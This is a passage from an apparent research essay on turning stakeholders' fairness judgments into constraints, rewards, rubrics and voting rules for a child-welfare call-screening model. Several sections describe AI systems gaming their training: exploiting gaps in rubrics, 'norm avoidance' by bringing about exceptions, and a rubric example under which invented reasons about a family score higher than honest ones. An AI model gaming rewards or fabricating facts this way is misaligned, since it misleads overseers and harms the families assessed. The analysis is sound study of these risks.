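The demand that no group's accuracy should fall becomes a rule that no group's error rates may exceed the original model's. This rule can conflict with equalized odds. Suppose the original model catches 80% of high-risk children in group A and 70% in group B, and no available model does better for group B. Equalized odds then requires catching a smaller share in group A, which would break the rule. S5, who wanted both, would have to choose which takes priority.

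*Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of this difficulty by aiming to make the worst-off group as well off as possible. If the best model with equal accuracy across groups is right 70% of the time for each group, then a model that maximises the lowest accuracy is right at least 70% of the time for every group. A group may still do worse than under the original model, however, so this goal would meet S8's objection to levelling down only in part.

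S6 wanted more accuracy for larger groups. This needs no special treatment, because a model that minimises total errors already favours groups with more cases. S4 and S6 also wanted more accuracy for children at greater risk. This requires weighting errors, and the choice of weight can have surprising effects. If a missed high-risk child in group A counts three times as much as a mistaken flag, the cutoff for flagging a family in that group falls from 50% to 25%. If group A's risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the model then misses about 6% of high-risk children instead of 25%, but it flags 56% of low-risk families instead of 25%. Its overall accuracy for group A falls from 75% to 69%. Counting both kinds of error three times would avoid this loss of accuracy, but it would leave the cutoff at 50% and change nothing unless the groups had to share a cutoff or a limited number of investigations.

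A developer could also rank the goals, first minimising the number of missed children in the group at greatest risk and using the other goals only to break ties. On its own, this rule would flag every family in that group, because then no child in it would be missed. The developer would need to add a limit on false positives.

Treating parity as a goal suggests allowing some gap between groups. Agarwal and colleagues mention a guideline in US employment law under which each group's selection rate should be at least four fifths of the highest group's. In the example with 100 cases per group, the flag rates of 35% and 45% have a ratio of 78%, which falls just short. But if selection means getting a good outcome and an investigation is a burden, the relevant rates are those of families not flagged. These are 55% and 65%, and their ratio of 85% meets the guideline.

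P1 thought similar rates were ideal but not essential, so it might be enough to break ties between equally accurate models by choosing the one with the smallest gap. S3's wish that labels match demographic data can also be written as a constraint, with a separate target for each group. In the example, the model would have to flag 40 cases in group A and 20 in group B instead of 45 and 35.

Two kinds of condition have no such form. S8 and P2 objected to adjusting a model to hit a target, which any constraint, weight or tie-break based on the gap does. The county can still find out where the model performs worse, as S8 wanted, by measuring error rates without training on them. S5 thought the fairness of a gap depends on its cause, but error rates don't show the cause. Two models can have identical error rates even if, for instance, the gap arises in one because a group has less data and in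 the other because that group's cases are harder to predict. A constraint on the rates treats both models alike.

### Inferring trade-offs from comparisons of models

Weights and tolerances require numbers, and metric elicitation tries to infer them from a person's choices between whole models. Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, assume that someone judges a model by a weighted sum

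a · TN + (1 − a) · TP,

where TN is the share of all cases that the model correctly leaves unflagged, TP is the share that it correctly flags, and a is an unknown weight between 0 and 1.

The method relies on the best cutoff being equal to the weight a, so finding the cutoff a person likes best also finds their weight. Flagging a family with risk q gains (1 − a) · q on average, and not flagging it gains a · (1 − q), so flagging is better when q > a. Someone who values a correct flag three times as much as a correct decision not to flag has a = 0.25, and their ideal model flags every family with a risk above 25%.

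The software finds the person's preferred cutoff by repeatedly narrowing a range. It takes five evenly spaced cutoffs, asks the person to compare the results of each neighbouring pair, and keeps the half of the range that contains the favourite. Each round of four comparisons halves the range, so 20 comparisons narrow its width from 1 to about 0.03.

Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, were the first to try this with people. Ten university-educated participants aged 25 to 28 chose between pairs of systems for diagnosing cancer, shown side by side with charts of how many patients out of 100 each system labelled correctly and incorrectly. The researchers then compared each person's inferred weight with their answers to 15 more random choices. For nine of the ten people, the weight predicted at least 13 answers. The researchers had no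 simpler method for comparison, so they could not say how good this result was.

The inferred weights on correctly clearing a healthy patient ranged from 0.031, for two people, to 0.359, for one person, which implies cutoffs of about 3% and 36%. If people disagreed this much about call screening, one person's ideal model would flag a family with a one-in-ten risk and another's would not.

All ten participants knew that missing a cancer was worse than a false alarm, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. That supports asking for comparisons instead, but participants found the comparisons hard too. They struggled with the practice questions about conditional rates and wanted to know what each kind of mistake would mean for a patient. In child welfare, people disagree about the consequences of each kind of mistake.

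Adding groups makes the task harder. Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, extend the formula to

(1 − λ) · cost of errors + λ · cost of gaps between groups,

where λ now measures how much the person cares about equality. For two labels and two groups, each model has four error rates, so a respondent has to weigh eight numbers in every comparison. The method infers the weights on errors first, then the weights on gaps, and finally λ, and the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of weights. Ali and colleagues tested only the version without groups.

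Even a well-measured λ may misrepresent what someone believes. Consider a simplified version with one error rate per group and two groups of equal size. One model errs in 25% of cases in both groups, and another errs in 15% of cases in group A and 25% in group B. The first model's loss is (1 − λ) · 25 and the second's is (1 − λ) · 20 + λ · 10, so the second is better only if λ is below one third. Anyone who rejects levelling down would choose the second model, because it is better for one group and no worse for the other. But if group A made up only a tenth of cases, the same choice would require λ to be below one eleventh. So a person who applies the same principle everywhere can need a different λ in counties where the group sizes differ.

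### Group rules in reward-based training

Recent work applies constraints, with penalties for violating them, to systems trained on rewards, including language models. In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) add group constraints when they train a reward model and let the software learn the size of the penalties. In a test on census data about employment, the version trained for parity reduced the parity gap from 3.7 to 0.7 percentage points without losing accuracy. It left the gap in equalized odds almost unchanged at about 11 points, while the version trained for equalized odds reduced that gap to about 7. Choi and colleagues also prove that fairness in the reward model carries over to the system trained on it, within limits that depend on the size of the smallest group.

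However, their "parity" requires the reward model to match recorded human preferences equally well across groups, which is not the rule that participants heard about. If people nearly always choose to flag the family in group A, a reward model that predicts those choices equally well for every group satisfies the constraint and reproduces the imbalance. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) instead requires prompts from different groups to receive similar average rewards. *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) limits the difference between the total rewards that two groups obtain. A participant's agreement to equal flag rates does not support any of these three rules.

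Eaton and colleagues extend the pricing game to systems that make a series of decisions. They require each group to receive at least a total reward of α over H steps, and they change the reward at each step to

r(s, a) + Σ λ_g · ( r(s, a) · g(s) − α/H ),

where r(s, a) is the original reward for action a in situation s, g(s) is 1 if the situation concerns group g and 0 otherwise, and λ_g is that group's price. When a group falls short of α, its price rises and decisions that benefit it earn more. At any given prices, a developer can use ordinary reward-based training.

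Their method can handle very many overlapping groups, which matters because a model can treat Black children and girls fairly on average while failing Black girls. Five yes-or-no attributes produce 32 combinations. The method produces a mixture of policies that meets the requirement on average, though any one policy may violate it badly. Eaton and colleagues propose to correct this by counting each policy's shortfalls without letting another policy's surplus cancel them. They tested this on artificial networks, not on decisions about people.

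*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) keeps norms out of the reward. It represents them as obligations, permissions and prohibitions, and its system puts compliance ahead of reward instead of trading one against the other. A separate reasoning component uses arguments from several stakeholders to decide whether a norm applies in a given situation. This could accommodate S7's exception to parity for cases of alleged sexual abuse.

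When a norm has exceptions, a system may learn to bring about the circumstances that switch the norm off, a risk that Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. A screening model that only reads files could not do this, but one that also helped to classify allegations might. The approach also checks compliance one situation at a time, which suits a ban on speeding better than a rule about proportions. The reasoning component would need a running count of flags in each group to detect a breach of parity.

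## Using people's stated reasons as the reward

Formulas for comparisons and group rules leave out most of what participants in the child-welfare interviews said. S5 thought the fairness of a gap depended on its cause, and S6 objected to one prediction because the child had no other parent to rely on. A language model can read both remarks, even though neither is a comparison or a proportion. Researchers can give the model a person's reasons in their own words, ask it to judge new cases by those reasons, and use its judgments as the reward.

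### From a conversation to a reward

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) presents a version of this approach called Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment (IRDA). It builds a separate reward for each person from a conversation of about 15 minutes. In the first study, participants watched a simple game on a six-by-six grid. The grid has four orchards, each owned by one character, and the characters can pick apples or collect garbage. Participants taught the system what it would mean for the blue character to act respectfully.

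To start with a few varied examples, the software groups similar recorded episodes of the game and shows the participant the most typical one from each group. The participant judges whether the blue character behaved respectfully and explains why in one to three sentences.

A language model then reads these explanations, guesses which criteria the participant is using, and proposes others. In an example from an earlier version of the paper, Blair, Larson and Law's *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024), the model might guess that the participant cares whether the blue character stays in its own orchard, and suggest also considering whether it picks up garbage or steals apples. The participant replies, and can go back and explain the first examples again if they have changed their mind.

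Next, the software looks for episodes that it cannot yet classify. The language model reads the whole conversation and a text description of each episode in a second pool, and assigns probabilities to the answers "respectful" and "disrespectful". Its uncertainty about an episode τ is

U(τ) = 1 − |p(1|τ) − p(0|τ)|,

where p(1|τ) is the probability of "respectful" and p(0|τ) the probability of "disrespectful". Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give an uncertainty of 0.9, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.02. The participant explains the most uncertain episode, and the explanation becomes part of the conversation. In principle this repeats until every episode falls below a chosen threshold, but the researchers limited each participant to one round to save time.

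This formula measures only how evenly the model is split between two answers. Suppose a model for call screening has misread a participant and assigns a 97% probability of "high-risk" to every family on public assistance. The uncertainty is 0.06, so the software will not ask about these families, and the participant gets no chance to correct the mistake. Only the varied examples at the start might reveal it.

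The final reward is 1 if the language model assigns a higher probability to "respectful" than to "disrespectful", and 0 otherwise. This doesn't require training a new reward model, because the language model takes the conversation as input each time it scores an episode.

This kind of reward can use answers that the comparison-based methods had to discard. It can evaluate a single case, as S6 did, and let one fact change the importance of another. Participants in the game often judged sequences of actions, such as whether the blue character collected garbage before picking apples. IRDA's language model can apply such a criterion because its input is the whole episode, unlike that of a Markov reward. A model given one family's file at a time would still be unable to assess statistical parity.

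The approach takes a lot of computation because training a system can require millions of judgments, and each would need another query to the language model. Blair and colleagues suggest having the model write the reward once as computer code, which would take less computation but be less flexible.

### What the two studies found

After the conversation, each participant labelled the same 50 cases. The researchers used 30 to train small neural networks for comparison and kept the other 20 to test every method.

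| Method | Respect in the game (21 people, balanced accuracy) | Driving dilemmas (9 people, accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| IRDA | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without the reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on one person's 30 labels | 59% | 79% from numbers, 67% from images |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% from either |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on respectful episodes and the accuracy on disrespectful ones. Random guessing therefore scores 50%, even if one label is much more common.

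In the game, IRDA did better with four examples per person than the individual networks did with 30. The network trained on all 630 labels from all participants did no better than chance, because people meant different things by respect. Blair and colleagues found 12 criteria in the conversations. One participant used a single criterion, three used seven, and only one pair of participants used exactly the same set.

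The driving study used dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Participants agreed with each other more in this study. Eight of the nine wanted to minimise deaths, and eight considered whether pedestrians were obeying traffic rules. Networks that received each dilemma as 26 numbers predicted people's choices much better than IRDA, which had six examples per person. The networks also learned from labels given in the same sitting as the test labels, whereas IRDA had to predict the test labels from the earlier conversation.

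For child welfare, these results suggest that conversation is most useful when people disagree and have time for only a few judgments. The 14 fixed pairs in the interviews are fewer than half the labels that each individual network received. But with a balanced accuracy of 68%, the reward still misclassified roughly one case in three, averaged over the two kinds of episode.

The benefit of reflection is also less certain than it appears in the table. In the driving study, IRDA beat the comparison model without reflection by 12 percentage points, but with nine participants the 95% confidence interval ran from 4 to 27. According to the 2024 version, the researchers made the comparison model from the same conversations but gave it only what participants had said before the reflection, so IRDA had more information about each person. Asking participants for longer explanations, without suggesting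 any criteria, might have helped just as much.

The system used GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, although according to the 2024 version, GPT-4 Turbo generated the guesses about people's criteria. There seems to be no public rerun with a newer model, so it is unclear how many errors came from a weak model and how many from incomplete explanations. A stronger model should apply a stated criterion more reliably, but it would still have to guess at criteria nobody mentioned. One participant in the driving study gave "vibes" as the reason for several of the hardest choices.

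Blair and colleagues tested the reward but did not train an agent with it. They cite earlier research in which agents were about as accurate as the rewards used to train them.

### Reflection or steering

IRDA's suggestions changed what some participants meant by respect. Many started with a simple idea, such as staying in one's own orchard, and their definitions became more detailed during the session. Blair and colleagues cite five people who clarified or revised their definitions with the help of the suggestions. Two of the five used the suggestions to narrow their criteria, and two others began to think about respect in ways they had not considered. Another participant saw the suggestions and kept the original definition. Seven of the 21 participants went back to explain the first examples again.

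Blair and colleagues regard this as reflection. They cite psychological research suggesting that people often form their preferences as they answer an unfamiliar question, so a participant may have no finished definition of respect at the start. They also cite consumer research in which people reported their preferences more accurately after being prompted to reflect. On this view, someone who had not thought about garbage but decides on reflection that it matters has improved their answer. A good human interviewer also raises possibilities that a participant may have missed.

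It could be called steering because a language model determined which possibilities were raised. It suggested garbage and stolen apples but could have suggested something else. If many people talk to the same model, they may all move towards the idea of respect reflected in its suggestions, and a developer who later compares their answers would mistake this for agreement. In call screening, a model that suggested considering a family's use of public assistance would introduce one of the most disputed features in the file.

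The accuracy figures cannot show whether the model steered participants or helped them reflect. Participants labelled the test cases after the conversation, so either would widen IRDA's lead. Suppose the model persuades someone that picking up garbage is respectful, and that person then labels the episodes accordingly. IRDA predicts those labels well because the conversation contains the new criterion. The comparison model has only the earlier explanations and does worse.

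An experiment could separate the two by varying the suggestions and their order. Every participant would first label a set of cases without help. A control group would then get only open questions, such as "What else matters to you here?" Two other groups would see the same two lists of suggested criteria in opposite orders and label similar cases after each list. Each list would include a decoy criterion unrelated to respect, such as whether the blue character moves clockwise.

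A gap between the two groups after their first list would prove little, because a suggestion can remind people of something they really care about. The more telling result comes after both groups have seen both lists:

- If people were reflecting, the two groups should now use much the same criteria and ignore the decoys.
- If the model was steering them, their criteria should still depend on which list came first or last, and some people should have adopted a decoy.

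This would need more people than the original study. If 50% of one group and 30% of the other used a criterion at the end, researchers would need about 93 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The groups could also agree because both lists omitted the same thing. In a child-welfare version, parents or caseworkers could write one of the lists to guard against this. Researchers could also use the first set of labels, collected before any suggestions, to check how well the final reward matches people's initial views.

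Even asking people to check a model's work can affect their later answers. In *AI and My Values* (2026), participants examined the values a language model had extracted from their past chats, rated answers written in their persona, and then judged the model's explanations. The researchers found that participants' judgments at each stage shaped how they approached the next.

### Questions and stories written by language models

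In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had a language model lead the questioning without first guessing people's criteria. They recruited 388 people and tried three kinds of question written by GPT-4: specific cases to judge, yes-or-no questions, and open questions. After up to five minutes of questioning, GPT-4 used the transcript to predict how the person would answer new questions about which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept.

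The researchers measured the probability that GPT-4 assigned to the answer the person gave. If GPT-4 put 80% on "yes" and the person answered "no", it scored 0.2. In six of ten comparisons, questioning people produced better final predictions than asking them to write a paragraph about their preferences, and most participants found being questioned no more demanding. Yes-or-no questions beat the written paragraph in all three subjects, but the study was too small to rule out chance for the moral questions about stealing bread.

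Li and colleagues also checked whether talking to the model had changed people's views. They compared the share of "yes" answers to each test question between people who had talked to GPT-4 and people who had only written a paragraph, and found no shift. This suggests that the model didn't push everyone in the same direction, but the comparison would miss a model that moved some people one way and others the opposite way. These questions were also less suggestive than IRDA's lists of criteria.

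Their study also shows why a stated reason can make a poor reward. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, but later accepted one ending in .edu. A system that followed the written rule would have rejected an address the participant considered valid. The researchers also tried replacing participants with language models playing invented people. This worked for articles and email addresses but not for moral questions, which is a reason not to use simulated parents or social workers in child welfare.

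Later work chooses questions more systematically. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) explicitly estimates what is still uncertain about a person's preferences, which led to more useful questions and better predictions than relying on a language model alone. *VISTA* (2026) estimates a person's values from a few survey answers, picks the next question by how much it is likely to improve predictions, and stops when further questions would add little. These methods reduce the number of questions, but a question chosen to predict someone's answers may not bring out their reasons.

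In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) collect reasons and also let participants judge between them. A GPT-4 chatbot asked 500 Americans what an AI assistant should consider when answering a difficult request, such as one from a Christian girl who is thinking about an abortion. If someone replied with a slogan, the chatbot asked what they had paid attention to in a similar choice of their own, or what someone they admired would pay attention to. It then wrote a "values card" that the person could edit, with a title and a list of things to attend to. The format makes vague words more precise. For honesty, the paper shows three different cards, which are about matching claims to the evidence, avoiding misunderstandings, and speaking in a way that feels authentic.

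GPT-4 then wrote short stories in which a person moves from one value to another. Participants decided whether the person had become wiser, and a majority of yes votes added a link from the first value to the second. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 links. The researchers found the winning values with PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages, which passes support along the links. If some people judge value A wiser than B, and others judge D wiser than A, D also benefits from the votes for A.

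About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. One finding suggests that the graph can also identify values informed by experience without anyone choosing experts in advance. The value most often stated by people who had considered an abortion or had one rose towards the top as more people took part, while a simple vote count would have moved it down slightly.

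Steering is a concern here too, because GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves the method open to bias from the model. A researcher could test for this bias by showing other participants the reverse story, in which the person moves from the second value to the first. If majorities approved of both changes, the stories would be producing the agreement. The graph had only one small cycle, which is evidence against this, but GPT-4 also selected the changes to write about, so participants may rarely have seen a reverse story. The paper leaves training a model on the graph to future work, so its figures measure people's approval of the graph, not how a system trained on it would behave.

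### Interviews run by AI

A language model could conduct hundreds of fairness interviews at once without a researcher present. Several studies from 2026 compare AI-run interviews with surveys or human interviewers.

*AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) found that AI-run interviews brought out considerations and arguments that a comprehensive standard survey had missed. Respondents knew they were talking to a machine and still rated it above the midpoint for friendliness, clarity and impartiality. Text and voice interviews produced different styles of answer, so a researcher who mixes them may mistake a difference between formats for a difference between people.

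*AInterviewer* (2026) randomly assigned participants to text-chat interviews with either a trained human or an AI about how university students seek help. The AI interviews produced more text overall because the software wrote its questions much faster. Answers given to human interviewers were rated slightly more specific on average (3.8 against 3.5), but the difference could be due to chance.

This work does not require a large commercial model. *Can AI interview?* (2026) reports acceptable interviews from a seven-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, running on the researchers' own computers. Running the model locally would matter in child welfare, where participants may describe their own families and a county may not want transcripts on a company's servers.

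*AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) warns of shallow follow-up questions, misunderstood answers and summaries that leave out relevant details. A developer could instruct an AI interviewer to ask whether a "yes" to a group rule meant that the rule was necessary, was sufficient or should be enforced. But if the interviewer's summary left out S7's "with an asterisk", the developer would receive an unqualified vote for statistical parity. Keeping the full transcript would at least let someone check the summary against it.

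### Written criteria as a reward

Once people have given their reasons, developers can write them up as a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses such lists to train models on tasks that have no single correct answer. *ExecRubrics* (2026) describes the usual calculation. A second language model, the judge, decides whether an output meets each criterion, and the reward is

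score = Σᵢ pᵢ · zᵢ / (sum of all positive pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the number of points for criterion i, and zᵢ is 1 if the judge finds that the output meets it and 0 otherwise. Criteria that describe faults have negative points.

This has become an established way to train language models. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes systems that use rubrics for open-ended questions, where answers vary too much to check against an answer key. In one study it covers, combining rubrics for open-ended questions with automatic checks for closed ones worked better than either alone.

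People without training can write rubrics with some help. *iRULER* (2026) gives users feedback on whether their criteria are clear and whether the levels differ enough. In its final experiment, six people were satisfied after about two rounds of revision, and the average score for their rubrics rose by 7.5 points out of 100. They wrote criteria for texts such as science fiction and paper abstracts, where mistakes do little harm.

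Researchers can also use a rubric to test a participant's reasons against their judgments. *ExecRubrics* measures a rubric by how often it gives the higher score to the answer that people prefer. A researcher could likewise write a rubric from a participant's spoken reasons in the child-welfare interviews and check whether it reproduces their choices on the 14 pairs. Where it fails, the researcher could ask the participant whether the reason or the choice was wrong.

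A model can learn to exploit gaps in a rubric during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) therefore adds criteria as new weaknesses appear in the model's outputs. Many of the additions require evidence, and some discourage tricks such as listing too many details. This makes the rubric harder to game, but no stakeholder asked for the new criteria. If a rubric is supposed to represent what parents and social workers consider fair, someone would have to check the additions with them.

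The judge can also reward the wrong quality. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) examines a language model trained to argue about moral dilemmas with a reward for its own arguments. During training, its answers changed from exploratory analysis to direct verdicts in shorter, simpler sentences. Of the style features the researchers measured, the reward most favoured words of necessity, such as "must". A screening model trained this way might learn to sound certain about a family without giving better reasons.

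### A remark about public assistance as a written rule

Neither a fixed weight nor a pairwise constraint can express S8's remark that public assistance may either protect a child or indicate that the family is struggling. In words, the rule is easy to write:

- Do not treat public assistance as evidence of risk in itself.
- If it meets a need that would otherwise endanger the child, treat it as lowering the risk.
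- If the family needs it because of a crisis that is still affecting the child's care, treat that crisis as raising the risk.
- If the reason is unknown, leave the risk unchanged.

A current language model could apply these instructions to a file that contains the relevant facts. According to Cheng and colleagues, the AFST mainly uses data on the children and adults involved, earlier contact with child welfare, criminal history and use of public assistance. The rule would fail where it needs information that these data don't include.

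| What the rule needs to know | What the data are likely to show |
|---|---|
| Whether the family uses public assistance | Yes |
| Why the family needs it | At most indirect clues, such as the type of benefit |
| Whether it covers what the child needs | No |
| Whether a crisis is still affecting the child's care | Only if it led to an earlier referral or another official record |

The missing facts can also corrupt the reward. Suppose a language model writes a short assessment of each family, and a developer turns S8's rule into this rubric:

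- 3 points for using the reason for the assistance to decide whether it raises or lowers the risk;
- 1 point for noting any missing fact that could change the assessment;
- minus 4 points for treating assistance itself as a sign of risk.

The positive points add up to 4. If the file gives no reason, an honest assessment that records the gap and leaves the risk unchanged scores 1/4, or 0.25. Another assessment might contain an invented reason, for example that a parent lost a job and the benefits have since steadied the household. A judge that sees only the assessment would give it 3/4, or 0.75, so training would favour invented reasons.

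The developer can fix this by giving the judge the file, counting the first criterion only when the file contains a reason, and deducting 4 points for any reason the assessment gives that is not in the file. The honest assessment then scores 1, the only point available, and the invented one scores −4. The developer could also remove the reason from files that have one and check whether the model's assessment returns to neutral. Some participants in the child-welfare interviews imagined missing details too, but they did so aloud, so a researcher could hear it.

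Even with these repairs, the rule would do little for most families. When the file doesn't include a reason for needing help, the model leaves the risk unchanged, just as it would if it ignored public assistance. S8's distinction would matter only if the county recorded why families need help. A screener could ask the hotline caller, but a teacher or neighbour who is worried about a child may not know why the family receives benefits.

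## Disagreement between people and changes of mind

S8's rule about public assistance came from one person. A county that wanted to learn from all twelve participants would have to combine conflicting answers, and some participants might answer differently if asked again a week later.

### One pair, different winners

In pair 14 of Cheng and colleagues' interviews, five participants wanted only the younger boy's case labelled high-risk, three wanted only the older girl's, and four wanted the same label for both. A plurality vote picks the answer with the most first choices, so it would label only the boy's case high-risk, although seven of the twelve participants chose a different answer.

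The Borda rule uses people's full rankings. With three options, a first choice earns two points, a second choice one and a last choice none. The interviews did not record second choices, so applying the rule requires two assumptions. The first is that everyone who favoured one child ranks equal priority second. The second is that the four people who wanted equal priority are indifferent between the other two options, so each person gives those options half a point each.

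| Option | From the five who favoured the boy | From the four who wanted equal priority | From the three who favoured the girl | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boy first | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| Equal priority | 5 | 8 | 3 | 16 |
| Girl first | 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 |

Equal priority now wins, and it also wins both head-to-head votes, seven to five against the boy and nine to three against the girl.

The assumption about second choices may be wrong, because "equal priority" could mean labelling both cases high-risk or neither. Someone who favours the girl might prefer that the county investigate the boy's case rather than ignore both children. If all three of the girl's supporters ranked the boy second, he would win with 15 points to 13 for equal priority.

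The pairwise algorithm by Jung and colleagues keeps both demands and weights them, here at 0.75 for the boy scoring at least as high as the girl and 0.58 for the reverse. With no tolerance for small gaps, a model that scored the boy 20 points higher would add about 0.12 to the weighted violation total, while one that scored the girl 20 points higher would add 0.15. If fitting the data accurately requires different scores, the algorithm therefore penalises a gap less when the boy's score is higher.

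The three people who favoured the girl do not get the result they wanted under any of these methods, but their answers have different effects. In the plurality vote, their answers do not change the result. Under Borda, with the original assumptions, they add three points to equal priority's lead over the boy. In the pairwise algorithm, they increase the penalty for scoring the boy higher.

### Models that vote for people

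A county could not assemble twelve people to judge every hotline call. Virtual democracy replaces them with software that learns each person's preferences in advance, predicts how that person would judge a new case, and combines the predictions using a voting rule. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) proposed an early system of this kind for ethical dilemmas in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, using data from the Moral Machine.

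Some of the predicted votes will be wrong, so Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, looked for voting rules that would probably give the same result with predicted preferences as with real ones. They prove that Borda is robust in this sense and that a large family of rules based on head-to-head majorities is not. Pair 14 helps show why. Suppose the software wrongly predicts that one of the four people who wanted equal priority would put the boy first. Equal priority still wins under Borda, by 15 points to 13.5, but its head-to-head vote against putting the boy first is now tied six to six.

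In the best-known trial with real stakeholders, *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that passes surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries. Staff chose a recipient for each donation by hand, often for convenience, and 20% of recipients got 70% of the donations. Sending food to places with greater need would be fairer but could mean longer drives for volunteers.

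The 23 initial participants were donors, recipient organisations, volunteers and staff. Each first compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in features such as distance, poverty rate and the time since their last donation. Software used these choices to fit a model with a weight for each feature. Participants could also write their own scoring rules as a second model. They then looked at example decisions from the two models and picked the model that represented them better. For each new donation, every participant's model ranked all the recipients, and the Borda rule combined the rankings. In tests on past donations, this method distributed food more equitably than the human dispatchers had, without losing efficiency.

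The dispatcher saw each recommended recipient's Borda score along with its average rank among donors, volunteers and the other groups. The vote could override a minority, but the dispatcher could still see if volunteers, for example, had ranked the top recipient low.

Borda can also let a minority win. Suppose three people rank family X first, Y second and Z last, while two people rank Y first, Z second and X last. Y wins by seven points to six because the two people in the minority rank X last. If nobody had reported family Z, X would have beaten Y by three votes to two. This protects the minority, but it is also a drawback for call screening, because the order of two families would depend on who else had been reported that day.

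*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) compares voting rules by a standard that protects minorities. Roughly, a group that makes up a fifth of the voters should be able to block the fifth of the options it likes least. A rule designed for this standard came closest to meeting it. Among the usual rules, Borda did best and plurality worst, on both simulated preferences over written statements and real preference data.

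### Discussion before the vote

Voters can only choose among the answers they are offered. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) argues that combining individual preferences is therefore not enough for democratic control of an algorithm. In pair 14, for example, nobody could propose that the county find out more about both families before labelling either.

Discussion could also remove some disagreements before anyone counts votes. Participants who imagined different details behind the same card might agree once they heard each other's stories. People who disagree about whether a twelve-year-old can explain what is happening at home could ask someone who interviews children for a living. Other disagreements would remain, such as those over how much extra risk to one child justifies an unneeded visit to another family.

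In *WeBuildAI*, people mostly deliberated alone. Lee and colleagues had them alternate between comparing cases and writing rules, so that they could check each against the other and find flawed rules or inconsistent choices. Philosophers call this goal reflective equilibrium, a state in which someone's principles and judgments fit together. The credit-rating participants who negotiated a shared fairness metric in teams deliberated in the more usual sense.

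Group discussion, unlike any voting rule, gives a minority the chance to persuade the others. It also exposes the minority to pressure, and if a team reports only the agreed metric, readers can't tell who gave in. Researchers could check for this by asking everyone to answer privately before and after the discussion. If the three people who favoured the girl in pair 14 all changed their answers but could not explain why, the agreement would have little value.

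### Keeping several rewards

Recent methods avoid choosing a winner during training. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train several reward models and give each a weight, so that the models disagree in the same proportions as people do. For options A and B, the share of the models that prefers A is

p̂(A, B) = Σⱼ αⱼ · 1[rⱼ(A) > rⱼ(B)],

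where αⱼ is the weight of model j, the weights add up to 1, and the bracket counts as 1 if model j gives A the higher reward and 0 otherwise. The set is calibrated if this share matches the share of people who prefer A.

In pair 14, five of the eight people (62.5%) who chose between the children put the boy first. A single Bradley–Terry reward can record this split as a difference of 0.51 between the two cases, but a system trained to maximise that reward would favour the boy every time. Two reward models could preserve the split, one favouring the boy with weight 0.625 and one favouring the girl with weight 0.375. The four people who wanted equal treatment are left out because the method assumes that no reward model ranks two options equally.

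Halpern and colleagues build the set one reward model at a time, training each on the errors left by the earlier ones. They tested this on four datasets of text written by language models, three rated by people and one by other models. Two to four reward models matched the raters' disagreements better than any single reward that always ranks one answer above the other could. Gains tapered off at around six models.

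The method is convenient because it doesn't require a record of who gave which answer. But pairwise answers cannot reveal the mix of views behind them, so no model in the set represents parents or social workers. A developer can also remove models that disagree with the population unusually often. Halpern and colleagues aim to keep out extreme views that most people would strongly reject, and they prove that removing these models does limited damage to calibration. But the test measures only how often a model disagrees with people, so it could also remove an unusual view based on first-hand experience.

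Several rewards still have to lead to one decision about a family. Halpern and colleagues describe three ways to use them:

- show answers from all the models, or merge them into one;
- let the user pick the model that suits them;
- draw a model at random according to its weight.

Random draws would preserve the minority's share of decisions over many cases, but two identical families could get different labels by chance. Letting each screener pick a model would make a family's label depend on who answered the phone. Showing screeners the disagreement fits call screening best, because the score is already advisory. A screener who saw that the models split five to three would know the case was contested, and the supervisor would still have to decide.

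In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) group people instead. Everyone shares one reward for each value, such as safety or privacy, but each group has its own weights on the values and its own trained system. People compare two courses of action and say which serves each value better and which they prefer overall, or that they are indifferent. A minority keeps its own weights only if it is large and distinct enough to form a group. Otherwise it gets the weights of the nearest group.

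This assumes that people mostly agree on what each value means and disagree only about how important it is. That may be true in medicine, the researchers' example, but participants who taught a system about respect in a simple game meant quite different things by the word. Separate systems also suit decisions that affect only the person making them. But parents who want different screening policies live in the same county, and the hotline can't apply each parent's preferred policy to that parent's neighbours.

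### How often people change their answers

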